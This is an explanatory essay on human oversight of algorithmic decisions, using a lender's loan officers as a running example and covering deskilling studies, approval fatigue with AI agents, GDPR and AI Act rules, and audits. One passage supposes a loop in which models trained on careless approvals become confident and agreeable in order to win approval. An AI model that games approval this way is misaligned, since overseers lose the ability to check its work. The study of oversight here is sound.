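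These results are provisional, because they cover about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial, from one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate their method. They also asked Llama 3, an open-source language model, to decide the same cases, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. That is weak evidence about AI in general, because Llama 3 is now an old model and the researchers gave it only a short prompt and the score's inputs.

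They also looked for a rule for deciding when to show the judge the recommendation. With new crime as the outcome, the best rule they found was to show it only when an arrestee had relatively high scores for both missing court and new crime, and the system had flagged a risk of violence. This would have reduced the judge's error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

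## Does overseeing a system wear down the judgement it depends on?

Experiments on automation bias mostly last a single session, so they can't show what happens to a loan officer who works with the same model for five years. She might learn its weaknesses and get better at correcting it. The more common worry is that she would get worse, because watching a system that is usually right takes patience and gives her little practice.

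### Bainbridge's irony

Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this worry in 1983. Applied to the lender, it goes like this:

1. Officers used to decide all 10,000 applications themselves, so they learned what an ordinary file looks like.
2. The lender automates the 9,500 applications that its model handles well and leaves the officers the 500 hardest.
3. Those 500 need more skill than the average application did, but the officers now get a twentieth of the practice, and they rarely see an ordinary file to compare an odd one with.
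4. One day the model fails, perhaps because a recession changes who repays. The officers must then take over all 10,000 applications after years of not deciding the ordinary ones.

As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the problem, the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to intervene when it matters most. If a model fails once in ten years, officers get almost no experience of failure. Those who once did the work by hand can rely for a while on what they learned, but those who join later may never learn to judge an ordinary application. The argument does not establish how much skill people lose or how fast.

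### Attention, awareness and skill

An overseer can get worse in at least three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

In a lapse of vigilance, the officer stops reading the file carefully, though she could still judge it well if she did. The lapse can happen within an afternoon, and a break may be enough to fix it.

An overseer can also lose situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is going on. Suppose an automated system has been handling an overdue loan for six weeks when it hands the case to an officer. She may be alert and very experienced, but she doesn't know what the system has promised the borrower. A clear record of the case might help her, but a break won't. Gaube and colleagues count situation awareness among the things that determine whether an overseer can act at all. The idea is old in human-factors research, and *What Did the Agent Actually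 Do?* (2026) cites work on it by Endsley from 1995.

Loss of skill probably takes longer. The officer reads carefully and knows the history of the case, but she can no longer tell whether a fishing business's accounts make sense, so she needs practice at judging them.

Even a moderate loss of skill could make the officers' review harmful. Officers with a sensitivity of 1.4 who override 2 per cent of the model's right recommendations will override about 25 per cent of its wrong ones, which improves the lender's decisions. If their sensitivity fell to 1.0 and they still overrode 2 per cent of the right ones, they would override only about 15 per cent of the wrong ones. They would then correct about 150 decisions a year and spoil 180, so the lender would do better without their review. A manager would see in the log only that overrides had fallen from about 440 to about 330, and could easily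 take this as a sign that the model had improved.

### What happened to the endoscopists

The best-known measurement of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for detecting polyps and then used it on some dates but not others. They compared 795 examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after.

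The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

This was an observational study, however, and other things besides the tool changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have differed from the old ones. The centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls. Budzyń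 and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a more ordinary three months tends to follow an unusually good three.

Even with the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had the tool, although that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps something other than a loss of skill lowered detection in the later months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI do worse than before on days without it. If so, trials that compare days with and without the tool would exaggerate how much it helps.

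Even if the tool caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time can't explain the decline, because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. That is also a reason to doubt that these doctors forgot how to find adenomas. The researchers suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it, which sounds more like a lapse of vigilance than a loss of skill.

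A Norwegian trial fits this interpretation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

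| | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after the tool's removal differed significantly from its rate at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But their trial could have missed a modest loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and new doctors naturally improve over more than a year, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

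In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unassisted detection rates held up after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls the result a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling in medicine. So there is only weak evidence that doctors lose skill permanently, and somewhat better evidence that they slacken while they are used to having help. All these studies measured how well doctors work alone, which matters if they have to take over from a tool that has failed. Whether doctors also get worse at noticing the tool's mistakes is a separate question.

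### Approving an agent's work

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out many-step tasks with little direction. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Suppose a loan officer uses an agent to prepare files. It asks her permission to open a bank statement, then to email an accountant, then to update a record. If she has already approved 49 harmless requests, she probably won't think hard about the fiftieth. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. To judge the request properly, she would have to follow the agent's plan, its written reasoning, the tools it has chosen and what they returned. The agent produces all this faster than she can read it.

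An agent's user may want a file finished by lunch, but if she also oversees the agent, she should stop it whenever something looks wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the longer she works like this, the less of the thinking she does herself, until she can no longer check the agent's work.

The argument's last step rests on research on over-reliance, developers' accounts of their own flagging attention, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity. This support is suggestive at best, because people may misjudge their own decline and writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent.

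### How people supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced software developers how they supervise coding agents. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work and did most of their checking afterwards, which was hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer who wanted to change a font size first spent "quite a bit of time understanding the code". Each time the agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again, in case it had changed something else.

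Many therefore took shortcuts. Some judged the agent's work by the quality of its plan, assuming it had followed the plan, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. But they didn't do this everywhere. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Checking some code more closely than other code could be a sensible use of limited attention.

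These developers had mainly lost awareness of a particular program. They could still program, but they didn't know this code as well as they would have known code they wrote themselves. The interviews all took place in summer 2025, so they can't show whether the developers' skills were declining. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The study is also not fully independent of the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, because Passi is an author of both.

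A more recent study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), suggests that tiredness isn't the whole problem. Its 36 participants oversaw a coding agent whose work contained defects. Their detection rate varied substantially between tasks, but their confidence hardly varied. They ran tests and inspected the results, but left out the particular check that would have revealed a hidden defect. At times they also misread the results they had. A loan officer would make a similar mistake if she carefully checked the sums on a bank statement but not whose account it was. Telling her to concentrate harder wouldn't help much, because she already believes she has checked.

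It may be easier to prevent an agent's mistakes than to catch them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. They compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Some computer-use agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, let users intervene directly by taking control of the browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026).

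The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people faced more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they could see. With plan-based strategies, agents took fewer problematic actions, but people didn't become correspondingly better at intervening. Whether they intervened also depended on recognising that a risky moment needed their judgement. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximising human involvement isn't enough. These results support the developers' habit of putting effort into planning, but they offer little evidence about how months of supervision affect a person.

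### A loop through the training data

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that tired overseers could make future systems harder to oversee. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback, so careless approvals could shape the next model.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Overseers get tired and approve things without checking them | Developers' own accounts, and older research on automation |
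| People favour output that is fluent and agreeable | Research in which users preferred models that validated them more often |
| Companies treat approval as a sign of success | Existing practice, since they often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove |
| Training on careless approvals produces confident, simplified output that is even easier to approve carelessly | Inference from the other steps |

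Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a possibility. It could arise without anyone intending it, wherever a company measures approval but wants well-checked decisions. A lender could create a similar loop without any agents. If its officers stop overriding refusals because they are tired, and it retrains the model on their decisions, the training will reinforce those refusals as correct. The strength of the effect would depend on how much of the training data comes from inattentive people and whether anyone checks that data.

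Some people think the cognitive effects are overstated and will fade as users adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The two tasks do differ, but the Norwegian trial gives some support to the more optimistic view, at least on lasting loss of skill.

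A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that somebody still has to read the explanations with the same limited attention, and that no interface can make up for a shift that is too long or an overseer who lacks the necessary expertise. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that tools could warn people when the evidence in front of them can't support the conclusion they are about to draw.

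Others expect better-aligned systems to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences can't replace oversight if users prefer output that makes them less sceptical. That seems a good reason to keep overseers for now, although it doesn't show that they do much good.

### Changing the work

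Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend combining several. There is little direct evidence that most of them work when people supervise agents, so it makes sense to ask which kind of decline each could prevent.

Planned friction is meant to prevent lapses of vigilance by making the overseer think before she approves. She might have to record her own view first, which has had some success in experiments on advice, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" If the question appears fifty times a day, however, she will probably learn to click through that too, so friction should be reserved for decisions with serious consequences. Users may also dislike it, as Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

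The simplest way to save reviewers' attention is to require fewer reviews. An officer who reviews 300 of an agent's proposals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If only 60 need her approval, she has eight minutes for each. She could also review related steps together, and software could check anything that doesn't require judgement. This fits Gaube and colleagues' view that the frequency and effort of interventions affect whether they are feasible.

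The danger is that nobody looks at the other 240 proposals, so the lender has to know which ones matter. It could start with those that are hard to reverse, then check a small random sample of the rest to find out what the rule misses. Users also need enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small divergences become serious failures, according to a primer from the Social Science Research Council based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory.

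Rotation could mean moving people between different tasks, or having them do the same task sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Changing tasks should relieve boredom and fatigue. The Polish study casts some doubt on the second kind of rotation, because its doctors already used the tool on some days and not on others. If the tool did cause their detection rates to fall, regular work without it wasn't enough to prevent this.

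Practice might therefore work better as a deliberate exercise with feedback. Suppose officers decided 200 live applications a year without seeing the model's recommendation. If they were right in 80 per cent of cases and the model would have been right in 90 per cent, the exercise would lead to about 20 extra wrong decisions a year. Practising on old files would avoid those errors and take only the officers' time. They could also learn the outcomes immediately, at least for loans the lender had approved. It would be better to give them the results for a whole batch at once, since people who learn outcomes one at a time may start to make predictions that are too extreme.

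A lender also needs a way to tell whether its officers' judgement is getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and arranging a break, a change of task or retraining for anyone who misses them. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less and less time on each review while approving as much as before. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance, and that a measure can become less useful once people work towards it. For example, an officer who knows that her manager times her reviews can leave a file open without reading it.

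These remedies mostly try to manage the overseer's attention, but the job itself may also be bad. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* reports on eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for a three-month statistics course with 159 students. Each tutor had to read and comment on at least five anonymised conversations a week, alongside teaching and marking. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and collected four questionnaires.

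The tutors found the work mostly tolerable and had a good deal of freedom. But they disliked the repetition, couldn't see whether their comments had any effect, and felt little connection to the students or to each other. Five conversations a week is a light load, so fewer review points alone probably wouldn't have made the work interesting.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* also describes two changes the researchers made to the interface towards the end of the course. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on made the task more stimulating, and a feature for sharing conversations with colleagues gave them a sense of community. These findings are about how the work felt. With only eight tutors and no comparison group, the study can't show whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

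The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, and they had some reason to be. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, and the team used it to update the assistant only once. A better screen can't solve that problem. If a loan officer reports every month that the model misreads building work, and it still refuses the next baker, the officer will eventually stop reporting it.

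## What does a person add besides accuracy, and does a legal duty of human review secure it?

Suppose the lender tests its officers and finds that their overrides correct as many decisions as they spoil. If only accuracy mattered, the lender could let the model decide every application and save the officers' salaries. Many people would still object, for reasons that don't depend on officers making fewer mistakes than the model. They might say that somebody should consider the baker's own circumstances, that she should be able to respond to the reasons for a refusal, or that a person should be accountable for it.

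### Judging the individual case

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. By this he means that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without being compared to earlier cases or generalised from them. A credit model generalises by design, because it estimates the baker's chance of default from what happened to earlier borrowers with similar figures. The lender could add a field for building work, but this would only move her into a smaller group.

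*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) connects this idea with Aristotle, who thought that nobody could make correct general statements about some things, including human behaviour. On this view, a human in the loop can consider information the algorithm doesn't, and can reason about mitigating circumstances in ways that an algorithm could not.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq doubts that algorithms are special in this respect. He points out that designers can give an algorithm individual facts, and that good human judgement often relies on generalisation too. An officer who believes the baker's explanation probably does so partly because she has met other shopkeepers who were having building work done. Governments also require seat belts and vaccinations on the basis of population statistics. Huq therefore sees no obvious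 objection to using such statistics to predict other things, like how likely a defendant is to miss trial.

Huq finds the objection more plausible when the decision concerns what somebody has already done. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, infers from the odds that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. Punishing people on statistical evidence like the owner's wouldn't deter them, because the evidence would be the same whether or not they had broken the law. But deterrence, he argues, is the state's interest, so its absence gives the person punished no obvious ground for demanding a human decision.

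Sabera takes a stronger position on criminal punishment in *Beyond “Fairness”*. She argues that predictive tools such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to be rearrested, infringe a right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer wouldn't solve this. A loan decision is mostly a prediction and doesn't punish anyone, so these arguments apply to it less strongly. But the reason the baker's income fell is a past fact that one telephone call can establish.

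People may also give less attention to individual cases than they think. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes findings that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A judge who believes she is weighing every circumstance may be following a short rule of her own. This weakens the contrast between a person who considers the individual and a machine that applies a formula, though discretion is still useful because the judge could depart from her rule in an unusual case.

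Binns also warns that people may not get equal access to human judgement. Suppose the model refuses 1,000 applicants in each of two districts, and officers reverse 30 per cent of the refusals that applicants ask them to review. If 400 people ask in one district and 100 in the other, officers will reverse 120 refusals in the first and 30 in the second, even though they treat every request alike.

### Reasons that the applicant can answer

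The baker can contest a refusal only if she knows the reasons for it, has a chance to reply, and reaches somebody who can change the decision. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

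Contesting a decision goes further than learning how to get a better one next time. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes research on "recourse", which means telling people what would have to change for a different result. If the lender tells the baker that it would have approved her with an income £4,000 higher, she has a target for next year. To contest the refusal, she would argue that last year's income misrepresents her business. Ji also criticises research on human oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system and neglecting whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. Most of the experiments on overriding have this limitation because their applicants are only written profiles.

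Huq is also sceptical of the argument that taking part in a decision has value even if it doesn't change the result. He notes that defendants in American criminal trials usually take part through a lawyer, so the law mainly protects their choice of representative. States don't always give reasons for their decisions either. Police stop people in the street and appeal courts decline to hear cases without explaining why. Huq adds that machine decisions do have reasons behind them, because people chose the model's data, features and aims. Since those reasons were settled before the model was applied to the applicant, he thinks they may be harder to manipulate afterwards than a judge's.

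This is a good reply to the charge that a model's decisions are arbitrary, but it helps the baker less. She wants to argue about her own case, and a design team that settled its reasons three years ago couldn't have taken her building work into account. States often fail to give reasons, but that is also weak evidence that they don't owe people any. Huq himself accepts that existing practice is only a rough guide to moral value.

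Huq concludes that none of the usual justifications supports a general right to a human decision, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In the statistical sense, a credit model is well calibrated if about ten in every 100 borrowers it gives a 10 per cent chance of default go on to default. An auditor can check this across thousands of loans. But a model could pass that check and still misread the baker's accounts, so Huq's right would protect applicants as a group better than it would protect her.

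### Who answers for the decision?

When an officer signs a refusal, the baker has someone to question, and the lender has a reason to make sure the officer can defend the decision. But the officer may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame while the people who chose the system escape it.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green, who also co-wrote the algorithm-in-the-loop experiments, accepts that the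 officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but argues that the chief and the companies bear more of the responsibility because they decided to put such a system into use.

He also argues that human review lets an organisation promote an algorithm's strengths and then play down its role when criticised. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" that a person had to review.

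The argument that somebody should answer for a decision still stands, but it matters who that is. The loan officer can reasonably answer for ignoring what the baker told her, but not for the cut-off, which the credit committee chose, or the missing field, which the committee could have asked for. If only her name appears on the letter, the lender has made her liable without holding the committee accountable for its part in the decision.

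### Do the people affected find human review fairer?

Whether a process seems fair to the people it affects has practical consequences. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) notes that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. People's complaints about algorithms also resemble the philosophical objections. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on algorithmic decisions in which participants worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles.

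Most research on perceived fairness compares a person with a fully automated system, and people generally prefer the person. The lender can't infer from this whether applicants would value an officer who reviews a model's recommendation. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested a more relevant comparison in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They interviewed 21 people who let out property to holidaymakers, then asked 223 participants to judge scenarios in which a city looked for illegal holiday lets, with either a system deciding alone or a person and the system deciding together.

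Participants rated the combination as more able and more benevolent, and exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw more integrity in it. Those who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker tended to consider the process fairer. So human involvement may make a decision seem fairer more by making the decision-maker seem competent and principled than by making it seem kind.

The evidence is mixed, however. Yurrita and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one by members of their own team, that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and human supervision. The person supervised either every automated decision or only those about which the system had low confidence. In a third study, Nagtegaal found that adding a person could make simple decisions seem fairer, but did so for complex ones only when participants could compare the arrangements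 side by side, which real applicants usually can't do because they see only one.

Participants in the holiday-let experiment also only imagined the situation, and people who have just been refused a loan may react differently. An officer who approves everything unread might reassure applicants just as well as one who reads every file, as long as the applicants don't find out. Preferring human judgement can also make decisions less accurate. Huq describes how, in 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes and, under pressure from residents, returned to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate.

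### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. Refusing a loan generally qualifies. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A person may therefore review the baker's application only after it has been refused, and only if she asks.

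The word "solely" in Article 22 left a gap, because a lender might escape the rule by having an officer click "confirm". The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the applicant might have had no Article 22 rights against the agency, which was the party that knew how the score was produced.

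In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) read the ruling more broadly, to mean that a process still counts as automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. That seems a sensible extension, but the case concerned a score from an outside agency, so it doesn't directly settle how the rule applies to a lender's own model. They also cite a later judgment (C-203/22) that makes decisions easier to contest. It requires the organisation to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.

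Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud.

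These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not require overseers to catch a minimum share of errors.

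The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on when organisations may automate decisions. It replaces the UK's version of Article 22 with new articles, which keep strict limits on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations can automate other significant decisions more freely, provided they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also states more explicitly that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

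### What happens in German lending

Züger and colleagues studied consumer loans of up to about one million euros in Germany. They held a round table with 13 experts, then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and representatives of SCHUFA and the financial regulator.

A typical application proceeds as follows:

1. The applicant enters her details online or with the help of an adviser at a branch.
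2. The lender's system combines them with the bank's own records and an outside credit score.
3. It displays a green, yellow or red light. Green means that staff should generally approve the loan, and red that they should refuse it.
4. Yellow means that the system can't reach a clear recommendation. The adviser then contacts a risk analyst, who considers further information and decides largely independently.

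The yellow light is a simple form of deferral. The system refers a case to the analyst when its prediction is uncertain, but it doesn't estimate whether the analyst would do better. Züger and colleagues recommend referring cases this way in other complex decisions. This might not help the baker, because a bad quarter could give her a red light instead of a yellow one.

Staff can also bypass the lights. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment and was due to receive his pension in ten months. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the system registered only that he had no income. In another case, an employee processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave because the system couldn't represent their situation. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and propose adding it to Crootof and colleagues' list of human roles.

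These cases are good examples of individual justice, but they also show how unevenly people can receive it. An applicant at a branch can explain her circumstances, while an online form may have no box for them. Züger and colleagues expect that further automation could leave applicants as the only people who deal with the system, so a fair decision would depend on how well they fill in a form.

Discretion can hurt applicants too. One adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department turn down sound customers because another firm in the same sector once defaulted. A researcher described a lender that would refuse a loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looked good. An applicant would find that refusal harder to contest than a score, because she could hardly correct the employee's gut feeling.

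Incentives and understanding of the system affect how freely staff use their judgement. An analyst may be more cautious if her bonus depends on accurate forecasts rather than the volume of loans, and less willing to depart from the system's recommendation if the bank punishes individual mistakes severely. Some staff called the system AI and overestimated what it could do, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules.

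Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing, however simple, but the AI Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. Article 14 of the AI Act may therefore not apply to some of the systems in this study, even though their users could benefit from the same training and authority.

Because the study relies on what experts said about their work, it can't show how often staff handle special cases or whether the resulting loans are better. People who work in lending also have some reason to describe their judgement as indispensable. But the interviews make it hard to argue that human involvement in lending is always a formality, or that a single officer at the end of the process provides all of it.

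### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of algorithms that governments use: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk assessment tools in the United States. He found three approaches to oversight.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
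| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | Nominal involvement is enough to avoid the rule, and people already make the final decision in many of the most controversial uses |
| Require human discretion | 14 | Canada requires a person to make the final decision where a federal decision has a high impact | People often use their discretion to make decisions worse |
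| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State requires meaningful review of certain decisions that involve facial recognition | None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely, and its usual ingredients either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

The survey predates the SCHUFA ruling, the final AI Act and the UK's changes. These have dealt with part of his objection to the word "solely" but have done less about his two main objections.

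One of his arguments is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. He relies on evidence that reviewers miss errors and override good advice, though he acknowledges that the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's mistakes.

Green's other objection is that a duty of human review makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their discretion and the score was not the determining factor. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they may not. In his view, a court that doubted the quality of the scores should have examined the tool more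 closely instead of relying on judges to correct it.

Some official guidance suggests that regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This test could mislead a lender whose model is right in 90 per cent of cases. Officers who caught every error and never overrode a correct recommendation would still agree with the model 90 per cent of the time. They could look more independent only by overriding good advice.

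Green proposes moving the main burden from the reviewer to the institution, though he doesn't want governments to let algorithms run alone. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the use in writing. It would first ask whether the use would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was, as many critics say of facial recognition by police. If not, it would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous, transparent tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

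| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | People decide, with an algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | The algorithm decides all or most cases | People decide, with an algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that this improves decisions. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on laypeople, then testing the professionals who would use the system, and monitoring it once it is in use. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the written justification. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish reports on proposed surveillance technology, and the city council discusses them at an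 open meeting before deciding.

The proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, which addresses the problem of the moral crumple zone better than requiring another person to sign off would. It leaves some hard questions open. A loan to a salaried worker with a clean record may need little discretion and a loan to the baker more, but the lender can't always tell in advance which kind of case it has. Elected bodies may also approve bad systems. Green writes about government, and a private lender has no elected body to approve its system, so a financial regulator would probably have to take that role.

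### Making the duty testable

One reply to Green is that most of his evidence concerns the quality of decisions. An officer who adds nothing to accuracy might still listen to the baker and give her a reason she can dispute. However, Green cites experiments in which seeing a risk assessment led judges, law students and laypeople to weigh risk more heavily against other considerations. An officer who has just seen "refuse" may still talk to her but listen mainly for signs of risk.

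Better training and design might also help. Green calls this an open empirical question, but he doubts that they would solve the problem completely, because checking an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. He wants more research on remedies such as requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides.

A third response is to accept Green's evidence and conclude that the law should require proof that human oversight works. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to state what the person is there to do, which would make it possible to test whether she does it. Green himself would forbid agencies to rely on human oversight without such proof. Züger and colleagues similarly call for comparisons between partial human oversight and full automation that measure more than default rates.

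Different purposes need different tests. A lender can plant errors to see whether officers catch mistakes. If officers are there to hear applicants, the lender could write 100 test appeals. Half would contain a relevant and verifiable fact, such as an invoice for building work, and half would only express disappointment. Officers who reverse 30 refusals in the first group and five in the second are responding to reasons. If they reverse five in each, applicants can appeal, but the evidence they give makes no difference.

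A test would also make the Court's phrase "draws strongly" easier to apply. The lender could give officers copies of the same old files that differ only in the displayed score. If a lower score turns most approvals into refusals, the officers draw strongly on it. This would help show whether the decisions count as automated in law, but not whether they are bad, because relying heavily on an accurate score can be sensible.

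Responsibility is harder to measure than accuracy, but a regulator could at least check whether the person who signs off on a decision had the power, information and time to decide otherwise. If not, someone else should be held responsible for the result.

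## Where does human judgement enter an audit?

To find out whether officers have the power, information and time to decide for themselves, a regulator has to look at many decisions together in the audit loop. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, then communicating the results to stakeholders. An auditor has to make choices that no measurement can settle, just as an officer does when deciding whether to believe a baker about her building work.

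### From a question to a remedy

Suppose the lender's managers ask an auditor whether their model is fair to applicants. She has to choose a precise question and a standard, select cases, run tests, judge the results and recommend remedies.

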